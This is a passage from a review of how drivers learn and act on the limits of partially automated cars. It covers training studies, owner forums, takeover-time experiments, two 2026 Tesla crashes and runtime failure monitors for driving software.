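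The responsibility lesson transfers better to new situations because it doesn't depend on recognising them. A driver who is watching the road can respond to a cone, a loose tyre or something that isn't on any list. But the lesson doesn't cover where to expect trouble, and at the closed lane, an alert driver who assumes the car will brake may still wait too long. Training could combine the two lessons by teaching a short list of limits for common situations and a habit of watching for the rest.

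### Practice with staged failures

In a simulator, drivers can practise responding to failures instead of only reading about them. Matsuo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ebnali and colleagues (2019) in which both video and simulator training improved the speed and accuracy of takeovers. The simulator group was better at judging whether a takeover was necessary. These gains faded after a few takeover requests.

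Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposes a tougher course in which drivers train in simulators, as pilots do for both routine flying and emergencies. Drivers would face ice, fog, animals, debris and near-collisions. The automation would sometimes miss a hazard and sometimes react to one that isn't there. It would also correctly avoid some dangers that the driver hadn't seen, so that drivers learn when to leave it alone.

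Miller plans to test whether drivers remember what the course teaches and can apply it to new situations. One group would train only on routine situations, and another would also train on extreme ones. About a month later, both groups would return to drive through familiar situations and new ones that resemble them. Miller predicts that the second group would understand the system better, trust it more appropriately, and perform better in both routine and extreme situations.

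The paper reports no results. The closest evidence comes from the AAA Foundation's experiment with 16 drivers, described earlier. Those who met rare edge cases in a simulator scored higher on a questionnaire. This gives some support to the prediction about understanding, but the experiment had no month-long gap and did not test drivers on unfamiliar failures.

Miller suggests that dealerships and car rental agencies could offer the training, since good simulators are now fairly cheap. Simulating the right failures would be harder. A generic simulator can teach someone to take over quickly, but teaching the limits of a particular car requires simulating that car's failures, and its maker may not know them all. If the simulation fails in situations the real car would handle well, it could teach drivers to take over when they don't need to.

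### What other drivers report

Owners also teach each other. A group at Michigan Technological University studied this when Tesla widened access to its Full Self-Driving Beta in October 2021. The group kept 101 posts that described problems with the system and 95 replies, taken from several online forums and written between 11 October and 8 November. It dropped jokes, general chat and posts that contained only praise.

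To find the common failures, the researchers excluded 70 of these posts that weren't explicitly about drivers' problems and split the rest into 273 individual complaints. Two coders independently sorted the complaints into 16 categories. After an uneven first attempt, they revised their definitions and sorted the complaints again, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the most common categories, counting only complaints on which both coders agreed.

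| Complaint | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected position in or choice of lane | 71 | Drifts towards the centre of an unmarked road |
| Unexpected stopping or slowing | 43 | Brakes for no visible reason |
| Jerky driving | 22 | Brakes or accelerates suddenly |
| Timid driving | 20 | Hesitates to commit to a turn |
| Getting in the way of other vehicles | 17 | Follows too closely |

Most of these complaints were about behaviour that a human driver wouldn't expect, and relatively few described real danger. They can still help a supervising driver, who needs to know the car's normal behaviour to notice when something has gone wrong. Some posts identified an early sign of trouble. One driver was waiting behind another car at a red light, and when the light turned green, the Tesla tried to overtake using the left-turn lane. The driver had half expected this because the planned path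 on the screen kept jumping between following the car ahead and going round it.

Users described what the car did much more often than they explained it. Both coders classed 111 of the 196 posts and replies as observations of the car's behavior, but only 38 as resolving a problem in some way. Some users asked for details, such as which driving profile was on, or confirmed that the same thing had happened to them. One suggested switching off Sentry Mode, Tesla's security camera feature, to stop a conflict between Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Few could say why the car behaved as it did, since they had no access to the software.

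Some advice that owners share has little to do with limits. In Mamun and Mueller's interviews, one driver had learned from a colleague how to satisfy the car's check for hands by applying slight pressure to the steering wheel. Others swapped experiences in groups or watched YouTube. Judging from the interviews, people start with general information and later look for cases like their own.

Some evidence suggests that such reports can train other drivers. *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (Mamun and Mueller, 2023) describes two laboratory experiments that showed people simulated driving situations. Those who had first received information from Full Self-Driving forums were better at anticipating and recognising dangerous situations. But driving safely takes more than noticing danger in a simulated scene, and the experiments don't show how long the benefit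 would last for a driver at the wheel.

Forum posts are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Suppose a car brakes needlessly 200 times for every near miss, and drivers post about one needless braking in 10,000 but one near miss in 50. A reader would see equal numbers of posts about each. In the Michigan sample, both coders found frustration or anger with the system in 96 of the 196 posts and replies, so annoyance probably prompted many of them. But a driver preparing a legal claim may never post about a serious crash. The researchers excluded praise, which made sense for finding problems but makes the sample even less useful for estimating reliability.

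Drama also affects which reports spread. In February 2026, a video by Daniel Milligan, who said his Tesla had tried to drive him into a lake, drew more than 1.2 million views (Electrek, 2026). The video was worth knowing about, but its view count doesn't measure the risk near other lakes. The report included the software version, 14.2.2.4. Every such post should name the version, because an update can make advice out of date.

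It is sensible to discard old reassurances sooner than old warnings. If an update has fixed the fault described in a warning, drivers who still believe the warning take over needlessly. But if drivers believe a post that something "works perfectly now" after an update has broken it, they may not take over when they need to.

### Examples or causes

The driver approaching the cones and the patrol car at night could have learned about the danger in two ways. One is from a plain example, such as "it may miss parked vehicles". This warning is short and would help here even if nobody knew why the car misses parked vehicles. But a driver who takes it literally may not apply it to a trailer or an overturned lorry.

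The other is a causal account, which might go like this for a car with an older, radar-based system. Signs, barriers and bridges reflect radar just as vehicles do. The software gives little weight to reflections from things that have not been moving, so that the car doesn't brake for all of them, and relies on the camera to recognise a stationary vehicle. A parked patrol car is harder for the camera to recognise at night with cones in front of it.

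| Ahead of the car | A driver who knows the example | A driver who knows the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol car behind cones | Expects trouble | Expects trouble |
| Mattress in the lane | Has no particular expectation | Expects trouble |
| Slow tractor | Has no particular expectation | Expects the radar to help |
| Vehicle that the radar has tracked as it slows to a stop | May expect trouble | Expects the car to keep tracking it |

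The causal explanation covers more situations, but drivers can also use it to judge when to relax, which is dangerous if the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A simple explanation about stationary objects would not have predicted the Chengdu result, in which one car stopped for another car and a pedestrian together but not for either alone.

If nobody teaches drivers why a condition is dangerous for the automation, they are likely to come up with their own explanations. The Autopilot users interviewed by Salehi and colleagues attributed the danger of icy roads to hidden lane markings. An explanation based on grip would have covered every icy road, including those with visible lane markings.

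In the Level 3 experiment, the drivers who heard reasons did best. They may have done so because they understood the causes, but they could also have just remembered a number, since each explanation repeated the threshold, such as 230 metres for a curve, and road signs in the simulator showed the curvature of the bends. A fourth group that heard only "curve under 230 metres" would have helped distinguish these possibilities, as would a final test on a limit with the same cause but a different appearance.

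An explanation can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. Matsuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018) in which explanations given after takeover requests made drivers feel they understood the system better. The experimenters didn't check whether that understanding was correct.

Drivers can also learn rules, which are more general than examples and describe when a failure is likely but don't explain its cause. The Michigan group designed "rule cards" for this. Each card has one rule, several pictures illustrating it, and estimates of how reliable the rule is and how often the situation arises. One card covers the car's tendency to move towards the middle of roads without a centre line. Linja (2023) develops the method in *Explicit Rule Learning*, including cards for lane use and timid driving. For the closed lane, a card might show cones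 by day and by night, with patrol cars and with lorries, so that the driver doesn't tie the rule to one scene. The cards are weakest in their estimates of how likely a failure is. The group had to rely largely on its own judgement for these, because forum posts don't record how often the car behaved well.

### Finding causes in a system trained end to end

The radar explanation works because engineers wrote a rule about stationary reflections and can point to it. An end-to-end network may contain no such rule. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes the failures of learned driving systems as extremely hard to predict, and gives the example of cars that brake for no obvious reason. If manufacturers can't explain the braking, they can't give drivers an accurate account of its cause.

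Some lessons about why automation fails can outlast a software update because they concern sensors and physics. A camera dazzled by low sun or blocked by a lorry misses part of the scene, and no neural network can recover details the camera didn't record. Stopping distances also don't depend on how the software works. A new version may still respond differently to the missing information, for instance by slowing down earlier.

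Causes inside the network are harder to teach. It may be true that the training data contained few patrol cars behind cones, but a driver who learns this still won't know which other scenes were scarce or whether scarcity caused this failure.

Makers can still test a proposed cause without fully understanding the network. Suppose they suspect that the cones make the patrol car hard to recognise. They can simulate the same approach hundreds of times with the cones present, removed or moved aside, while keeping the light, speed and patrol car the same. If the simulated car brakes reliably only when the cones are gone, the cones cause the failure in that version of the software. Makers should then predict what will happen with a trailer or an ambulance and test those cases. The explanation is worth teaching only if it predicts new failures better than the plain warning about parked vehicles.

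Even a successful explanation of this kind would apply only to one version of the system and the scenes its maker simulated, and retraining could remove the effect or replace it with another. For lane closures, a broader instruction to slow down and take over before the first cone would be easier to remember. It would lead to some needless takeovers, but it would also cover a patrol car that the system misses for a reason nobody has found.

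## Why knowing a limit does not ensure a timely intervention

A driver who knows that the automation can miss a patrol car parked behind cones may still hit one. That knowledge helps only if the driver connects it with the scene ahead and acts in time. Knowing the limit helps much more with some of the steps involved than with others.

### Six steps from seeing to steering

Suppose the driver approaching the closed lane at night has read the warning about parked vehicles and believes it.

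| Step | How this driver can still fail |
|---|---|
| Look | Is choosing a podcast when the cones come into view |
| Recognise | Sees flashing lights but takes them for roadworks on the hard shoulder |
| Predict | Assumes that the car, which got through other closures, will get through this one |
| Decide | Can't choose between braking and steering without knowing what is in the next lane |
| Act | Needs time to move both hands from lap to wheel, or presses the wrong pedal |
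| Stabilise | Swerves clear of the patrol car but loses control or enters the path of a lorry |

Drivers don't always take the steps in this order. A startled driver may brake before working out what is ahead, which is often the right response. Researchers also can't observe the middle steps directly, so they have to infer what the driver expected.

A good mental model mainly helps drivers recognise and predict situations where the automation needs help. It does little for a driver who is looking at a phone, and it doesn't help a driver move a foot to the pedal any faster. This may be why DeGuzman's video about the driver's responsibility led to earlier takeovers than the one that listed the automation's limits.

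### Eyes on the obstacle

Drivers can also fail to intervene in time while looking at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments with automation that was highly reliable but needed supervision. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers met an obstacle that the car would not avoid, and 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at it.

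*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those 76 drives more fully. The car was a 2016 Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg, and a safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation. Each participant followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. That car then changed lanes abruptly, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

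The researchers had told the participants about this limit. Sixty had received detailed classroom training and the other 16 had read instructions. Both emphasised that the driver had to supervise, and the examples of situations that would need the driver included objects in the lane. During the drive, anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

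The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but did not prevent the crashes. Drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't, and responded no sooner. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage that Pipkorn and colleagues timed, from the first sign of surprise to braking, and some hit the object without ever putting their hands on the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the obstacle but doesn't understand that they need to avoid it themselves.

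A short wait was enough to cause a crash. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes hard needs about 27 metres to stop, which leaves 33 of the 60 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before the driver must brake. A driver who spends one of those seconds waiting for the car to slow probably can't stop in time, but may still have room to steer. The drivers could have seen the object earlier, when it came into view as they crossed a crest about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front hid it three seconds later.

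Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but the link is less certain because they rated their trust after the crash. Hitting the garbage bag may well have led them to conclude that they had trusted the car too much. The setting could also have encouraged participants to wait before intervening, since people on a test track with a safety driver on board might assume that nobody would let them come to harm.

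Watching the road may still have mattered in the experiment. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise a further analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. These drivers were looking at the obstacle by the end, but they may have had a poorer sense of what the car had and hadn't been handling.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar gap between seeing and acting in a driving simulator. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under partial automation than when driving manually, with less time left before a collision. Most drivers acted in anticipation of the hazards when driving manually. Automation made much less difference to how soon they first looked at a hazard, and one isolated difference in looking times may be a false positive, according to the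 paper.

### A bend and a false alarm

Some limits are hard to recognise even for a driver watching for them. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) drove real cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot on a winding country road. They found that a car could drift into the oncoming lane in tight curves because a regulation caps the system's sideways acceleration at 3 m/s². They then reproduced the failure in a simulator with 32 drivers aged 24 to 46.

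The simulated car drove for almost nine kilometres without a mistake. It then drove too fast into a bend with a radius of 190 metres and drifted over the centre line as another vehicle approached. A takeover message appeared about a third of a second after the car crossed the line.

With that cap on sideways acceleration, the system can take such a bend at no more than 86 km/h. To predict the failure, a driver would have to know the cap, estimate the radius by eye, work out the maximum speed and compare it with the speedometer. A driver can't tell from a manual's warning about tight curves whether a particular curve is too tight at the current speed.

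Thirty-one drivers had the automation on, and all 31 crossed into the oncoming lane. The other one, who had little confidence in such systems, steered through the bend by hand. None of the 31 was doing a side task, but 29 had their hands on or between their knees. On average, they took:

- 0.37 seconds from crossing the line to the first movement of the hands
- 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin steering
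- 0.65 seconds to turn the wheel as far as they were going to

The car spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane. The approaching vehicle was 2.75 seconds away when the car crossed the line, so drivers got back with about 0.8 seconds to spare on average. The drivers were alert and fairly young, and they reacted about as quickly as anyone could expect, but they saw no reason to steer until the car was at the line.

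Paula and colleagues conclude that drivers in this situation cannot avoid leaving the lane without an earlier warning. That is somewhat too strong, since the driver who distrusted the system stayed in the lane by steering through the bend by hand. But doing so in every bend would remove much of the reason for having the system on a country road.

Half of the drivers had experience with driver assistance and had read an information sheet based on Volkswagen's and Tesla's manuals, but they responded no faster than the novices. The experiment can't separate the effect of experience from that of the sheet, and with only about 16 drivers in each group, it could have missed a small benefit.

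The same 32 drivers also experienced phantom braking, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. A vehicle ahead moved into a turning lane, and the emergency braking system misclassified it as a stationary object in the car's path. The car sounded a collision warning and began to brake to a standstill while a truck was behind it. Drivers could stop the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

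Seven drivers overrode the false braking by pressing the accelerator. Nine didn't move their right foot, nine put it on the accelerator without pressing, and another seven pressed the brake. The information sheet had explained how to override false braking, but the drivers who had read it did no better than the others. Even the seven who succeeded took an average of 0.82 seconds to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. Five of them hesitated, and some moved their foot back and forth between the pedals.

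Paula and colleagues suggest that drivers under pressure can't recall what they have read and fall back on habit. Some of the hesitation was also sensible. When a car brakes hard and sounds a collision warning, something may really be in the way, and a driver who always pressed the accelerator would sometimes cancel a stop that would have saved a life. Drivers who had read the sheet knew how to override the braking, but they still needed time to check for an obstacle and decide whether to do it.

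The simulator also included a feature, modelled on Travel Assist, that could make the automation resume too early. When a driver took control, the automation stayed on standby and switched itself back on once the car was centred in a lane and the driver had stopped steering. A driver who steered round the first cones of a lane closure and then relaxed could return control to the automation before the closure ended.

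### A time budget for the patrol car

The time budget is the time between the first sign that help is needed and the last moment when action can prevent harm, so it is shorter than the time to impact. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a driver who first sees the patrol car at 200 metres would reach it in 6.7 seconds. But a car braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 64 metres to stop, so the driver has 136 metres, or 4.5 seconds, to start braking.

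The times in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how ordinary delays add up.

| Step | Time taken | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Look up from the navigation screen | 1.0 s | 170 m |
| Recognise a stationary car in the lane | 0.8 s | 146 m |
| Wait to see whether the car will slow | 1.5 s | 101 m |
| Decide to brake | 0.5 s | 86 m |
| Move the foot and press the pedal | 0.6 s | 68 m |

This driver stops four metres short of the patrol car. None of the steps is unusually slow, and a reasonable person might wait like this in a car that usually brakes by itself. If the driver waits one second longer, the car hits the patrol car at about 69 km/h.

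A driver may still be able to steer into the next lane when it is too late to brake, but only if they know that the lane is free. If a lorry or heavy rain hides the closure until the car is 120 metres away, the time budget for braking falls to 1.9 seconds, which is too short for the same sequence of steps.

Knowledge can shorten the wait more than any other step. A driver who has decided in advance to take over at every lane closure doesn't need to predict what the car will do at this one. Looking and moving the foot take as long as before, but cutting out the wait saves 45 metres, and the car stops 49 metres short. This is another reason to teach drivers simply to take over before the first cone.

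### Takeovers on request and takeovers without one

Researchers have measured takeover times in many experiments, but in much of that work the timing starts when the car issues a takeover request. By then the car has already detected a problem and predicted that it won't be able to handle it. In a silent failure the car gives no signal, so the driver has to detect the problem and predict that the car won't handle it.

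*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, the same figure Li and colleagues used for their estimate of how long drivers need. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task.

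Some drivers take longer than the 2.7-second average, so 2.7 seconds isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more in conditions with longer averages, so the slowest drivers in those conditions may take much longer than the average. Drivers also respond faster when they have less time, so the average depends partly on how much time the experimenters gave them. Studies usually stop measuring takeover time when the driver first brakes or steers, but the driver still has to stabilise the car after that.

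Most of those experiments took place in simulators. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues had 30 people ride on public roads in a car that drove itself for five or six minutes at a time before asking them to take over. Each person received four requests and could read or use a phone in between. After most requests, participants looked at the instrument panel before putting their hands on the wheel. The order and speed of their actions varied, but everyone had switched the automation off within ten seconds. This is reassuring for a conditionally automated car that can give ten seconds' notice, but not for the patrol car case, where taking 6.7 seconds would have ended in a collision.

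Paula and colleagues review several simulator studies of failures that occur without a takeover request. In one, drivers whose cruise control and lane centring failed to respond to a braking vehicle took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than people driving by hand. In another, a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane, and drivers using partial automation took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those already steering.

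Silent failures aren't easier to handle than other takeovers, even though these times look shorter than the 2.7 seconds for takeovers in general. The researchers measured from an event that was hard to miss, such as a gust of wind. There is no such event when a patrol car slowly grows larger in the windscreen. The averages can also leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no response time. In the Volvo test-track study, averaging only the times at which drivers took hold of the wheel would have excluded those who crashed without touching it.

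A silent failure is more dangerous still at Level 3, where the person is entitled to look away. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a failure in which a conditionally automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. On some drives, the message "Warning: Please Brake" appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away, and on others there was no warning. Their analysis of 50 people covers trust but not takeover times. Trust fell after drivers experienced the failures, and the presence or absence of a warning affected it more than the amount of traffic did. Beforehand, 90% had agreed at least slightly that they trusted their own ability to resume control if needed, which suggests that most people expect to manage a takeover before they have tried one.

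### Better automation and worse supervision

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the human operator the tasks that were too difficult to automate. The operator also loses practice at controlling the plant by hand, but has to take over when something abnormal happens, which is when manual control takes the most skill. Most of the time, the operator watches a process in which almost nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

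Victor and colleagues apply this to cars. The better the automation, the less attention drivers pay to traffic and the system, and the less able they are to resume control. In their test, the obstacle appeared after 30 minutes of driving, a delay that may have been deliberate.

Complacent drivers watch less because the system seems reliable. Drivers can also experience a loss of vigilance, a decline in the ability to keep watching that affects even those who are trying. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that some drivers lose track of the situation because they pick up a phone, and others because their minds wander unintentionally when supervising becomes monotonous. Knowing the system's limits might make drivers less complacent, but there is little reason to think it keeps their minds from wandering on an empty motorway.

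Koopman has argued that a lower failure rate can make a supervised automated car less safe. He was writing about professional safety drivers in prototypes, but the reasoning carries over to owners. Drivers stay alert if the car fails every few minutes, and even poor supervision does little harm if it almost never fails. The danger is greatest in between, when failures are too rare to keep the driver attentive but common enough to cause crashes. He concludes that supervision has to become stricter as a prototype matures, even though it is tempting to relax it. His curves are hypothetical, so they show that this middle range could exist, but not where it is or whether any car on sale is in it.

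The average distance between missed failures is the average distance between all failures divided by the share that the driver misses.

| System | One failure every | Share missed | One missed failure every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 miles | 1% | 10,000 miles |
| Improved | 1,000 miles | 15% | 6,667 miles |
| Mature | 10,000 miles | 20% | 50,000 miles |

The improved system fails a tenth as often as the early one, but its driver misses 15 times as large a share of the failures, so missed failures become more frequent. The mature system fails a tenth as often as the improved one, while the share its driver misses is only a third larger. If the failures are equally dangerous and the roads are the same, the mature system's driver is the safest of the three despite being the least attentive.

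The result depends on the share of failures the driver misses (the middle column), which nobody has measured for cars on the road. If the driver of the improved system missed 5% of failures instead of 15%, there would be one missed failure every 20,000 miles, and every improvement would make the car safer. Bainbridge's irony establishes only that the share missed rises as the system improves. The driver is worse off only if that share rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

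There is also a limit to how much inattention can offset improvements in the system, because drivers can't miss more than all of its failures. If drivers miss 1% of failures now, a system with more than 100 times fewer failures will leave fewer uncaught even if drivers stop watching. If they miss 15%, a sevenfold improvement is enough. Tesla's unverified claim of a 25-fold improvement in version 15 would, if true of dangerous failures, guarantee fewer missed ones as long as drivers had been missing more than 4% before. If they had been missing only 1%, relaxing too much could leave more failures uncaught than before. The risk of such an increase is therefore greatest when a system that people supervise well improves only moderately.

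### Tesla drivers who stayed alert

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman, Brown and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found much better supervision than this reasoning might suggest. They recorded 21 drivers in Teslas over about 323,000 miles, 112,000 of them on Autopilot, and identified the times when drivers switched the system off in a tricky situation. Drivers remained attentive enough to deal with these situations, and the researchers saw no sign that too much trust in Autopilot had seriously weakened their supervision.

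This evidence is valuable because it comes from ordinary trips over many months, without staged obstacles. It counts against the claim that people can't supervise a car. But 21 drivers are a small sample, and people who agree to have cameras in their cars may be more careful than most, or drive more carefully because of the cameras. The method also starts from disengagements, so it provides little evidence about failures that the driver never noticed and that happened to end harmlessly.

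The drivers also got plenty of practice, because a tricky situation led to a disengagement about once every nine miles, more than ten times as often as the early system in the table fails. On Koopman's account, drivers should stay alert in these conditions, so the finding doesn't contradict him. It also fits the later interviews, where Tesla drivers were tense with the error-prone Beta system but relaxed with Autopilot.

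Rare misses would be hard to find in any sample of this size. If drivers missed one serious failure every 50,000 miles, as with the mature system, 112,000 miles would contain about two. It is an open question whether owners of a 2026 car supervise it as well as these 21 people supervised theirs, and the MIT data are too old to answer it.

### Two crashes in 2026

Crash reports often leave it unclear who was controlling the car, so they are not always direct evidence that supervision failed. On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a person inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in July.

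According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street when it crashed. The Associated Press, in Fortune (2026), interpreted this as a sign that the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

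On these findings, the driver in the Katy crash, for whatever reason, pressed the accelerator and overrode the software's speed with a far more dangerous one, so the crash isn't an example of a driver failing to correct the automation in time. Drivers need to be able to override the software this way because they also use the accelerator to overcome phantom braking. The crash also shows that knowing a system was "on" explains little. The driver's statement agreed with the agency's finding that he had engaged the system, but it left out the most important fact, that he had pressed the accelerator.

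The crash in Fairfield, California, is much closer to the closed-lane case. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closure on Interstate 80, where officers were investigating an earlier fatal crash. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, flares and cones blocked four lanes. The Tesla entered at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode.

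The claim that the system was engaged rests mainly on that statement. Digital Trends (2026) reports that investigators had not independently confirmed it and that the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. A driver who was asleep can report having switched the system on, but can't know whether it was still on at impact or what it was doing.

If the car's data confirm his account, the software failed to respond to a closed road, and the driver failed at the first step because he was asleep. Knowing that such cars can miss a patrol car behind cones would not have helped him. It would also be unclear why driver monitoring had not woken him or stopped the car. If the data show that the system was off, the crash happened because he fell asleep while driving without automation.

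## How a car can recognise that it needs help

A driver who is asleep, or who is waiting for the car to brake, may not correct a silent failure in time. A runtime monitor can help detect such failures. It is a program that runs alongside the driving software and repeatedly estimates whether that software is about to fail. Rahmani and colleagues call this online detection, as opposed to the offline searches that developers run on stored data. Unlike an offline search, which can be slow and thorough, a monitor has to share the car's computer with the driving software and finish in time for someone to act.

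Most monitors produce a score, and the car alerts the driver when the score passes a threshold the manufacturer chose. The main methods differ in their inputs and in what they can miss.

| Method | What it reads | What it estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Map, position, speed, time, weather | Whether the declared conditions hold | Trouble inside the ODD |
| Sensor-health check | Raw images and other sensor signals | Whether a sensor is blocked, dazzled or broken | A clear view that the software misreads |
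| Uncertainty estimate | The driving model's output | How sure the model is | Confident errors |
| Novelty detection | Images, or the model's internal version of them | How far the scene is from the training data | Familiar things in a dangerous arrangement |
| Failure predictor | Any of these, plus records of past failures | How likely a failure is in the next few seconds | Failures unlike those on record |
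| Disagreement check | The plans of two separate systems | How far the plans differ | Errors that both systems make |

### Checking the conditions and the sensors

An ODD check compares the car's situation with the maker's list of conditions the system is designed for. If the system is designed only for motorways, the car looks up its position on a map to find the type of road. The map also shows where the motorway ends, so the car can warn its driver two kilometres ahead, which is more than a minute at 110 km/h. The other methods normally can't give that much notice. But the map may not show a closure that a road crew set up an hour ago, and a rule about heavy rain is useful only if the car can measure rain.

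A sensor-health check looks for signs that the sensors have lost information. Low sun saturates part of a camera image, dirt leaves a patch that stays the same while the car moves, and fog washes out contrast in the distance. A car with both cameras and radar can also compare the two, which a car with only cameras can't do. A strong radar echo where the camera shows nothing suggests that one of them is wrong.

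In fog, the monitor has to react to the fog itself, because by the time an obstacle appears it may be too late to stop. A car braking hard from 108 km/h needs about 64 metres to stop, so if fog hides a stationary lorry until it is 60 metres away, the car will hit it even if it brakes instantly. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car can stop within 60 metres only if it is travelling at about 73 km/h or less.

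### Confident errors

The driving model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In a system with a separate perception stage, the network attaches a probability to each judgement, such as 97% that the lane ahead is clear. Developers can also train several copies of the network from different starting points, run them on the same image, and measure how much their answers differ.

These probabilities are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. When it gives a 97% probability that a lane is clear, the lane should be clear 97% of the time. If the lane is clear only 90% of the time, the model is overconfident. Developers check calibration by grouping stored predictions by probability and comparing each group's probability with how often those predictions were right.

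A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated where it matters most. For example, a car spends so little time near cones at night that its model could be badly overconfident there and still look well calibrated over a year's driving. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for, which suggests that this pattern is likely.

If the network gives a wrong answer a high probability, the system can fail without warning the driver. Suppose the monitor alerts the driver whenever the probability of a clear lane falls below 95%. As the car approaches the closure, the network wrongly places the patrol car on the hard shoulder and gives a probability of 99.9% that the lane is clear. The car therefore doesn't brake, and the monitor doesn't alert the driver.

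Even perfect calibration would not prevent this. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 99.9% confidence to ten million predictions, about ten thousand of them will be wrong, and this monitor will raise no alert for any of those. The maker can use calibration to estimate how many such errors to expect, but not to identify them.

End-to-end models make this harder because they may output only a path, with no judgement about whether the lane is clear. Developers can have the model produce several candidate paths and treat a wide spread among them as a sign of uncertainty. But the spread is also wide when the car could safely pass an obstacle on either side, and it is narrow when every path runs through the same patrol car.

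Novelty detection instead checks whether the scene resembles the training data, which is only loosely related to danger. Rahmani and colleagues point out that an unusual object far from the road is an anomaly but no problem for the car, while high speed, poor visibility and a sharp turn are each normal but dangerous in combination. If cones, patrol cars and darkness are all common in the training data, a novelty detector could miss the closed lane.

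### Learning from earlier failures

If a driving model's failures follow a pattern, a second model can learn it. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool tried this in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), expecting more failures in heavy traffic, at complex intersections and in bad weather or light. They trained a camera-based driving model on recorded human driving, then measured how far its choices differed from the drivers'. They found that a second model could learn to predict the size of that difference from the scene. A difference isn't always a failure, though, since a person might pull round a parked van where the model would safely wait.

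Recent work applies the idea to end-to-end systems. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a small monitor that reads the numbers inside a driving model without changing the model. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the model's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map.
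2. It gives each element a risk score, using a separate simple formula for each of the three sources.
3. It pools the scores in a way that lets one alarming element stand out, while a long list of harmless ones has little effect.
4. It issues a single score, which training has linked to serious failures shortly afterwards.

On one driving model, DriveTransformer, the monitor had a ROC-AUC of 0.833 at predicting failures over the next two seconds, compared with 0.715 for a check of how consistent the model was from moment to moment. ROC-AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a random moment before a failure than to a random ordinary moment, so guessing would give 0.5. The monitor added less than 3% to computing time.

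Those tests used a simulated benchmark, and two seconds is short notice. At 50 km/h, it leaves a driver about one second to react before they must brake hard. At 108 km/h, the car travels 60 metres in two seconds, which is less than it needs to stop.

A monitor may not need to read the model's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared two failure monitors for VAD, another end-to-end model. A failure was a planned path that was too far, on average, from the recorded one. The monitor that read VAD's internal representation scored 0.868, while the one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. For software that maps the lanes as the car drives, a monitor of the output also scored higher than one of the internals (0.825 versus 0.780).

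The two preprints are compatible because they define failure differently and compare against different baselines. Given Advani's result, though, a monitor that reads internals should have to beat a well-trained monitor that doesn't, and ideally improve on it when the two are combined. Part of the high score may also have a simple cause, such as plans missing by more metres at higher speeds.

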